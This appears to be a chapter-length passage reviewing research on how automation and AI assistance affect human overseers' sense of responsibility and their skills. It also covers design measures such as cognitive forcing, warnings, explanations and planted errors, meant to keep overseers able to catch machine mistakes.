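Software that supports overseers can also change how responsible they feel. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, an AI system gave overseers a choice of one, two, four or six actions, and those with only one felt less responsible for a crash. Participants watched ten 40-second videos, each ending in an emergency, and then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. After the last video, which always ended in a crash, they rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

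The number of available actions had a large effect on how responsible participants felt. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, it accounts for about 36% of the variation in their ratings of their own responsibility, but only about 4% of the variation in their ratings of the AI system's responsibility. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI system did not change, but the results include a small, statistically significant difference between people with one action and people with six. Ratings of the system's developer did not differ significantly, so there is little sign that overseers who felt less responsible moved the blame to someone else.

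Participants with only one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less. Faas and colleagues see this as consistent with the usual view that responsibility requires control and knowledge. But participants with several buttons on the screen felt more responsible than those with one, even though they had no more control over the final crash.

A choice between useless options could therefore make a moral crumple zone worse, because overseers might blame themselves as well as being blamed by others. People given a single option could refuse it, but they did so in only about 3% of decisions, and refusing could not have saved the drone.

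The participants were not trained overseers, and nothing real was at stake. They rated only themselves, the AI system and its developer, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have blamed the company that put them in charge of the drone. No one else judged the participants. A jury that saw six buttons on the screen might assume that one would have worked, or excuse the overseer after learning that none did. Investigators of a real crash would have to establish what each button could have done.

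## What automation does to skill and judgement

Overseers need to recognise a machine's bad decisions and sometimes take over the work. People learn to do both largely by doing the work themselves, and automation takes much of that work away. Engineers and psychologists worried about this decades before hospitals and offices had AI systems.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automation removes routine practice and leaves people with the rare, difficult cases. The paper is about people who run automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operators keep the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

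Taking over from an automated system is hard partly because physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator, for example, can bring a process smoothly to a new temperature with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have lost this skill, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

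Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also need to know what the plant is doing when they take control. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. A takeover usually means something has gone wrong, so that person needs more skill than an ordinary operator but will often have less.

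The lack of manual skill may take a generation to appear. Many people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reports a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills". Their successors would never have learned those skills. A company could automate, see its overseers cope well for twenty years, and discover the problem only after they retired. Bainbridge adds that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever have to intervene.

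### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The displays showed wrong speeds and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so the two co-pilots had to fly the aeroplane by hand.

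No display showed a wrong speed for much more than a minute, and the crew could have managed the failure by holding a suitable nose angle and engine thrust. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. In less than a minute, the aeroplane was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew still did not recognise the stall. The aeroplane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the speed readings first went wrong.

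This closely resembles the situation Bainbridge described. The automation had been doing the routine flying and handed over to the pilots when flying was unusually difficult. But the crash is weak evidence that the pilots had lost a skill. The BEA found that the co-pilots had no in-flight training in handling the aeroplane manually at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, so they may never have had the skill they needed. The investigators also doubted that airline pilots' training in general taught them to recognise a stall and kept that ability fresh.

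The cockpit made the crew's task harder. It displayed no clear message that the speed measurements disagreed. The stall warning depended on a measurement that the computers treated as invalid at very low speeds, so the warning could stop while the aeroplane was still stalled. Other crews had also failed to apply the unreliable-airspeed procedure in earlier incidents, and nobody had identified and corrected the problem. Better training or a better display might have saved the flight.

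### Losing a skill, never learning it and not using it

Deskilling happens when someone loses an ability because a machine now does the work. People often use the word more loosely, for anyone who performs badly without the machine, but poor performance can have different causes, and each needs different evidence. A radiologist who misses a collapsed lung may have forgotten how to recognise one, may never have learned, or may still know how but have stopped looking closely because the software usually finds it.

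| Problem | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The person has lost the skill | The same people do worse unaided than they used to, while similar people who kept practising do not |
| The person never acquired it | Learners randomly assigned to use the machine do worse unaided than those who learned without it |
| The person has it but does not use it | Performance recovers quickly once people know that the machine is off and they must decide alone |

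The remedies differ as well. Practice can restore a lost skill, but someone who never had the skill needs to be taught from the beginning. Someone who still has the skill but has stopped using it may only need a different way of working with the machine.

### What experienced pilots can still do

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

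The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to steer, turned off. During arrival, the pilots strayed from 10% of their assigned altitudes with both off, compared with 2% on autopilot, but there were too few pilots to rule out chance.

Navigation was much worse. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, which all of them had learned to do but none still practised. Most could operate the equipment, but they often lost track of where the aircraft was and what to do next. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

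The researchers also made every airspeed display give false readings, much as the ice did on Air France 447, and turned off the alerts that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five increased thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

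The pattern fits an older experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, in which pilots did not fly for four months. Afterwards they could still control an aircraft well, but they were significantly worse at the mental parts of flying, such as remembering procedures and keeping track of position. If the same is true of other work, an overseer who rarely practises may lose the ability to diagnose a fault while still being able to perform the routine movements.

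Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who used less automation, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Forgetting is a likely explanation for the navigation errors, since every pilot reported considerable training in radio navigation, but a less certain one for the trouble with false readings. Pilots who practised dealing with puzzling instruments at their airline did no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse a few familiar faults. Some pilots may therefore never have learned to handle unfamiliar ones.

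Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing retain their mental skills better. However, easily distracted pilots might make more mistakes whether or not they had spent years using automation.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors who had become used to AI found fewer adenomas without it.

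In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the examination date determined whether the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues examined records from about three months before the change and three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

| Period | Examinations | Detection rate |
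|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points. The data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

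The main objection is that the study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned patients to the earlier or later period, and the doctors' workload changed between them. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each search lasted. The patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to age or sex.

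The results with the software on give another reason for doubt. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, and relying on it harms their performance only when it is off, the detection rate with AI should have been higher than the rate before the software arrived. It was 3.1 points lower, although that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or healthier patients could have lowered the later rates both with and without AI. Deskilling could also have lowered both, but only if it reduced detection with AI by more than the software increased it.

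Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time to forget something learned over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI may make doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors detected fewer cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support. Expecting support can have this effect long before doctors forget how to read the images. Hospitals could investigate by switching the software off for several weeks and telling the doctors in advance. A quick recovery would suggest that the doctors had stopped using their skill, and a slow one would suggest that they had lost some of it.

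The cause also matters for judging how much AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points on average. If the doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working alone because they used AI on other days, part of that gain would only make up for harm AI had caused.

Another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, seems to point the other way, and an editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes "a reassuring signal". Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order. Until such trials exist, the Polish result is a reason to measure doctors' unaided performance, but not a reliable estimate of how much AI reduces it.

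### Learning with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because it comes from randomised trials. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish secondary school. The trial covered about fifty classes, with four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

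In each session, the pupils practised mathematics problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam with no help. During practice, some could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a tutor version whose instructions, written with teachers' input, were meant to protect learning. A comparison group had no AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
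|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

If pupils without AI had scored 30% in practice and 60% in the exam, those with the ordinary chatbot would have scored about 44% and 50%. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the chatbot group was ahead. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that pupils often asked the ordinary chatbot for solutions and copied them, but did not think they had learned less as a result. Pupils with the tutor version more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves. The tutor version prevented nearly all the harm, but even a 127% improvement in practice did not lead to better exam results.

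AI can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group without hints, although the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly. Hints still leave the learner some work to do, which a copied solution may not.

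Working adults can miss out on learning in the same way as pupils. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, which lets a program handle several jobs at once. None of them had used this add-on before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

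The programmers with AI scored about 50% on the quiz, and those without it scored about 65%. (Anthropic's summary of the trial gives 67% for the group without AI, but 65% fits the reported gap of 4.15 points out of 27.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The group without AI learned more, even though four of its 26 programmers did not finish the second task in time.

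The largest gap was in debugging, the ability to find and explain errors in code. Overseers of AI-written code need this skill most. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned it by running into more errors and fixing them without help.

### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and found six ways of using the assistant.

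| What the programmer did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
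| Repeatedly asked the AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Programmers who used the AI to understand the code scored at least as well as the group without AI. Those who had it write everything saved a few minutes but learned much less. Those who relied on it to fix errors learned the least and took the longest.

These groups are very small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Someone who asks about concepts may be more curious or a better programmer to begin with. So although the trial shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, it does not show that a manager could prevent this by telling everyone to ask for explanations. Shen and Tamkin also gave the quiz straight after the tasks, so they could not tell whether the gap would last.

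The assistant in the study was a chatbot, and some programmers spent several minutes working out what to ask it. Shen and Tamkin did not test an AI agent, but they expect one to reduce learning more because it does the work without making the user think through each question.

AI can also raise people's performance without teaching them anything. Shen and Tamkin cite research on non-technical consultants whose technical abilities improved with AI but returned to their previous level without it. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants had not lost a skill, but if a manager had promoted them to check technical work, they would have been checking work they could not do themselves.

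Surveys are weaker evidence. Shen and Tamkin mention one by Gerlich that links frequent AI use to worse critical thinking, and another by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers reported less mental effort and lower confidence when using AI. Both rely on self-reports, and neither can establish that AI caused the difference. People who dislike thinking a problem through may use AI more, and less effort may only mean that the task had become easier. Self-reports may also miss a real loss, since the Turkish pupils did not notice that they had learned less.

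### Moral deskilling

Moral judgement may need practice as much as programming does. Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as a loss of skill at making moral decisions because of too little experience and practice. The idea comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. ANU's *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, sets out the reasoning behind it:

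1. Moral judgement is a form of practical wisdom, which people develop only through experience.
2. Machines that make moral decisions deprive people of that experience.
3. People who rely on such machines will therefore become worse at moral judgement, or never become good at it.

Doctors may learn to notice things that a survival estimate leaves out, such as a patient agreeing to treatment only to please a relative, by often having to choose which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed and explain the choice to families. If they always accept the software's choice, they have less reason to look for such things.

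Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, applied the idea to soldiers and warned that the risk remains even with a human on the loop, since an overseer may see thousands of decisions without making any. Leaving people only the most serious moral decisions does not solve the problem either. In the firefighting experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, the more autonomous robot passed only the most morally sensitive decisions to its human partner. Someone who worked with it for years would face the hardest choices without having practised on easier ones, which is Bainbridge's argument applied to ethics.

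Researchers have hardly tested whether moral deskilling happens. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found mostly conceptual and narrative work on it. The review mentions one quasi-experimental classroom study, which found a modest link between AI and students' development. The ANU plan argues that people can't wait for long-term studies because the technology is too new and too powerful, and it proposes philosophical analysis and psychological experiments instead.

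Several experiments show that AI can change people's moral opinions. This is different from a loss of skill, because people who change their minds about one case may be just as able to think about the next. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. Their judgements shifted, and the effect was stronger two weeks later. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice swayed people even when it came without an argument.

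Researchers could test automation's effect on judgement directly by randomly assigning trainee doctors to make triage decisions with or without an AI agent for a year, then giving all of them new cases to decide alone. The decisions would be hard to score because people disagree about which patient should get a bed. Researchers could instead measure whether the trainees noticed the relevant considerations, asked for missing information and treated similar patients alike.

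Such a test might show no effect. People make moral decisions at home and among colleagues every day, so automating one task at work may remove only a small part of their practice. Making the same painful choice hundreds of times might also harden a doctor rather than make them wiser. Vallor also discusses moral "upskilling" in later work, and a system that pointed out a neglected consideration could teach people to notice it themselves. For now, moral deskilling is a plausible hypothesis based mainly on an analogy with other skills.

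### Does lost skill matter if the machine is better?

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering the exact form of commands to matter less as AI writes more code. If a machine does a job better than people ever did, keeping everyone in practice may not be worth the effort.

Bainbridge's own account supports this reply in some cases. If a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, it should do so automatically when something goes wrong, and then nobody needs the skill to rescue it. If a failure develops within seconds, no operator could respond in time, however skilled, so the response has to be automatic. Bainbridge says that if no automatic response is reliable enough and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. In general, people can safely give up a skill when the machine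 handles every case it is likely to meet, fails safely, and produces results that someone without the skill can check.

#### Outages

The reply can still hold if the software is occasionally unavailable. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 points when it is on, and doctors who are used to it do 6 points worse than before when it is off, average detection still improves unless the software is off more than 57% of the time (8.1 ÷ 14.1). If the doctors in the trials had already become 6 points worse at working alone, the real gain from AI would be only 2.1 points, and the limit would fall to 26% (2.1 ÷ 8.1). Software that was off one day in a hundred would be below both limits. In the Polish centres, however, detection with AI was no better than before AI was introduced, so on those figures no gain would offset the loss.

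But a hospital can use the software and also keep its doctors in practice, so it should compare the cost of practice with the harm it would prevent. If the software is off for 1% of 10,000 examinations, a loss of 6 percentage points means that doctors find no adenoma in about six patients in whom they would once have found one. An airline's calculation is different because a single failure can kill everyone on board and an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. Even if automation prevents far more crashes than lost skill causes, the airline has good reason to pay to keep its pilots in practice.

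#### Unusual cases

A machine that is better than people on average can be worse on unusual cases, and its overall record may show little sign of this. The hypothetical X-ray system that recognised collapsed lungs by their drains did well on patients who had drains, but missed the collapsed lung of a patient who didn't. A radiologist who had learned to read the lung itself could have found it, but one who had learned mainly from the system's answers might have missed it too.

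Written procedures cannot fully replace this kind of skill, because nobody can write instructions for an unforeseen fault. Bainbridge points out the irony of training operators to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation.

#### Competent overseers

Losing skill does the most damage where people are supposed to check the machine. Suppose a system misreads 2% of films, and the radiologist checking it makes errors that are independent of the system's. The table shows what happens if the radiologist's accuracy when working alone falls from 95% to 85%.

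| Radiologist's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 films | Radiologist is right | Machine is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68 | 19 | 49 |
| 85% | 164 | 17 | 147 |

The less skilled radiologist still objects to nearly all of the system's errors, but also to three times as many of its correct answers as before. About one objection in ten is now right, down from more than one in four. The hospital might reasonably tell this radiologist to stop overriding the system, but then nobody would catch its errors.

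Studies of today's experts may therefore overstate how well people will oversee AI in future. The Polish doctors had decades of experience before AI arrived, and the pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment had all learned to navigate without a flight computer. People who learn the job with AI may be less able to correct it, as the programmers' debugging scores suggest.

An organisation also needs skilled people to establish that the machine is better, and to notice if an update makes it worse. Their skill matters less where the result is easy to check, as when a delivery robot brings a parcel to the right address. It matters most for moral decisions, such as the choice between Anna and Ben, because no test can settle them. People who could no longer judge such cases would have no sound basis for saying that the machine judged them better.

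## Design and training that keep overseers able to judge

A hospital that wants its radiologists to keep judging for themselves can change what the software shows them or how they train and practise. Researchers have tested software changes more often, usually in a single session with written or simulated cases.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept advice. For example, the software may ask for the person's own answer first, delay its advice, or show it only on request. Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

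*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test with AI advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants worked without it, some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others used one of three forcing designs: answering first, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking to see the advice.

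| Correct choices of ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on the meals that the AI got wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all meals because, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out, it also made people reject more of the AI's correct advice.

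The averages give a rough idea of the trade-off. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so forcing must have lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72% to 67%. With a gain of 19 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of 5 when it is right, forcing leaves overall accuracy unchanged if the AI is wrong about 21% of the time. A hospital whose system misreads one film in 200 would therefore lose accuracy through forcing, unless its doctors passed up correct advice less often than these volunteers did.

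Forcing designs also take effort to use. Participants found them more complex, and tended to trust and like the AI less in the designs that best protected them from its errors. Participants who enjoy hard thinking improved more than the others at choosing the whole replacement when the AI was wrong, but both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient. In the Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an expert expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate such designs better than consumers, who usually abandon them.

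In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion took about 11.5 minutes per case, against 10.5 for those who saw it first. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. The extra time might be worthwhile if forcing reliably prevented errors, but later results are less encouraging than those of Buçinca and colleagues. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

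### The heart-sound study

Oversight is particularly hard when a reliable machine starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice such a failure and whether cognitive forcing would help in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026).

Forty-eight physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They first read that the AI had achieved 96% accuracy in validation tests. But the researchers had set its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as another sign that something was wrong.

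Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI alone. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the failing AI but less accurate than the answer-first group's initial answers. They evidently caught some of the AI's errors, but on average they would have done better to ignore it.

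Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, three from each group. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the decline. Ten of them had seen the AI's answer first, and eight had answered first.

Cognitive forcing, which had physicians answer before seeing the AI's answer, did not improve accuracy overall. In the final block, the physicians who answered first were less accurate than the others (52% against 65%). Because there were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, the answer-first group ended up agreeing with it nearly half the time. Their initial answers were not significantly less accurate than in the first block, so they had formed their own judgement and then switched to the AI's answer.

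Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI. In the answer-first group, physicians' confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they had read the 96% figure at the start.

The result does not prove that forcing does harm. The two groups' accuracy changed in significantly different ways over the four blocks, but chance alone would produce a final-block gap this large about 9% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. The AI also failed unusually fast and completely, and always in the same order. The physicians had only a recording, its pictures and a few details about the patient. A doctor on a ward would have more evidence against a wrong answer, but also more distractions. A real fault might also develop too slowly to notice.

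Answering first carries less risk when the AI is usually right. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, AI advice rarely turned a correct first answer into a wrong one. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 57.5% of cases for clinicians with AI, 37.2% for clinicians without it, and 77.1% for the AI alone, so the clinicians with AI probably rejected or overlooked a lot of correct advice.

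Physicians' first answers can also help a hospital detect a failing machine even if no physician notices the failure. Suppose physicians working alone are right about 80% of recordings, and their errors are independent of the machine's. They would disagree on 26% of recordings with a machine that is 90% accurate, and on 44% with one that is 60% accurate. A physician who hears ten recordings could easily miss the change, but across 240 recordings disagreements would rise from about 62 to about 106. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers take on more of this monitoring, because they can see patterns across many patients.

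### Nudges and warnings

Training people to use AI does not by itself fully protect them from its errors. In the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong AI recommendations lowered physicians' scores even though the physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it.

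Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a behavioural nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A behavioural nudge changes how software presents a choice but leaves people free to decide as they like. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

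The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light beside each recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three AI models rated each recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green only if that average was 100%.

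Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the nudged group 7.6 percentage points higher. The data are compatible with a gain of 1.4 to 13.9 points. If the nudge helped only on the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points.

This is the most promising result for a change to the screen, but it has limits. Everyone in the nudged group saw both the accuracy figure and the lights, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. The 7.6 points are an average over good and bad recommendations, so physicians may have rejected more errors, made better use of correct advice, or both. The trial had no group without AI, and its registered plan called for a single supervised session of about 75 minutes, which is too short for people to get used to the lights and start ignoring them.

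The trial also made errors far more common than they would be in a good system. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, nine red lights in ten are justified. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong, only about one red light in 23 is justified, and doctors may learn to dismiss them as false alarms. The models may also share a blind spot. Three models can probably recognise an error planted by a researcher more easily than one they would all make themselves.

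A warning takes fewer resources than a panel of models, and its wording may affect how well it works. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of coloured cells, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Those who read the error rate followed fewer of its wrong suggestions and were less likely to repeat its mistakes when they later worked alone. But in another experiment, people who had read a general warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

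The physicians in the heart-sound study had read the AI's accuracy rather than its error rate. Vicente and Matute cite an earlier study in which the two framings had the same effect, so a hospital shouldn't expect much from only changing "this system finds 97% of abnormal hearts" to "this system misses three abnormal hearts in every hundred".

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation should help the overseer see where the machine went wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. Doctors accept 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they agree with it in 72 cases and decide 76 correctly. With explanations added, they accept 85% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. They now agree with the AI in 80 cases but still decide 76 correctly. A manager who measured only agreement would wrongly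 conclude that the explanations had improved the doctors' decisions.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar effect. Explanations written by a language model led people to rely more on an AI's predictions, largely because they accepted more of the wrong ones, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, but the explanation made them significantly more confident. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), written analyses by a language model changed neither accuracy nor reliance when people predicted strangers' incomes or whether offenders would reoffend.

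Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only if checking took less effort than solving the task. This fits *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, in which people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations protected them best from wrong suggestions, followed by partial explanations, which the researchers had designed to make people think, and then no explanation.

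Software designers should prefer AI explanations that point to evidence the overseer can inspect. A radiologist can quickly check an outline that marks the edge of a collapsed lung, but a doctor has to work through the whole case to check a paragraph about why a frail patient will probably cope at home.

Confidence scores are quicker to read than explanations, but they are useful only if they are lower when the machine is more likely to be wrong. They can fail to drop for the patients about whom an overseer most needs a warning. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that language models gave the same confidence scores for patients in contexts they had never been trained on as for textbook cases. In the meal experiment, telling people when the AI was unsure made no significant difference compared with giving an explanation alone. A hospital should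 check a score against the outcomes of its own patients before asking doctors to rely on it.

### Alternatives and questions instead of one answer

Software can also show several options and the arguments for each. This might have helped the farming cooperative's analysts, who would at least have known they had a choice to make.

The trial by Everett and colleagues comes closest to testing this in medicine. To broaden the doctors' thinking, their AI gave five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, although the task required only three of each. The researchers did not compare this AI with one that gave a single recommendation, so the doctors' improvement may have come from good advice alone.

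The options an AI offers can still all rest on the same mistake. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, the AI suggested four replacements for the ingredient it had identified. If it overlooked the rice on a plate, all four were replacements for something else, and none could be right, however carefully a person chose. Useful alternatives have to differ in their assumptions, and they take longer to prepare and read. They are better suited to decisions with more than one defensible answer than to reading routine X-rays.

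Software can also ask questions instead of making recommendations. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the behavioural-research company BIT, describes an experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Some had an AI that gave advice, some had one that encouraged them to reflect, and some had no AI. In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned of a better one that was free. Among people without AI, the share who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher when the non-refundable payment was large than when it was small. Direct advice reduced this effect to 16 points, but the reflective AI did not reduce it significantly.

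Neither version had a lasting effect, since people who had used AI did no better on similar problems once BIT removed it. Only 65% of people with the reflective AI and 70% with the advising AI finished the experiment, compared with 94% of those without AI. Because the rates for the two AI groups were similar, most of the dropouts probably disliked having to use and wait for an AI at all. The people who stayed may have been more patient, which makes the comparisons less reliable.

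### Planted errors

Planted errors test whether overseers are paying attention. Airport security software routinely inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could similarly mix films with readings known to be wrong into the day's work.

In *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), Mark Neely, a writer on AI governance, recommends that executives who rely on human oversight plant known errors, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. Neely argues for these measures but reports no trial of them. Experiments, including Anthropic's with dangerous commands, have shown that planting errors can expose weak review. They did not test whether it also makes reviewers more attentive.

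Planting errors could plausibly help overseers stay able to judge by giving them more to find. If a hospital planted 100 errors among 10,000 films read by a machine with a 0.5% error rate, the number to find would rise from about 50 to 150. With prompt feedback, radiologists would also learn which planted errors they had missed, whereas they may never find out about real ones.

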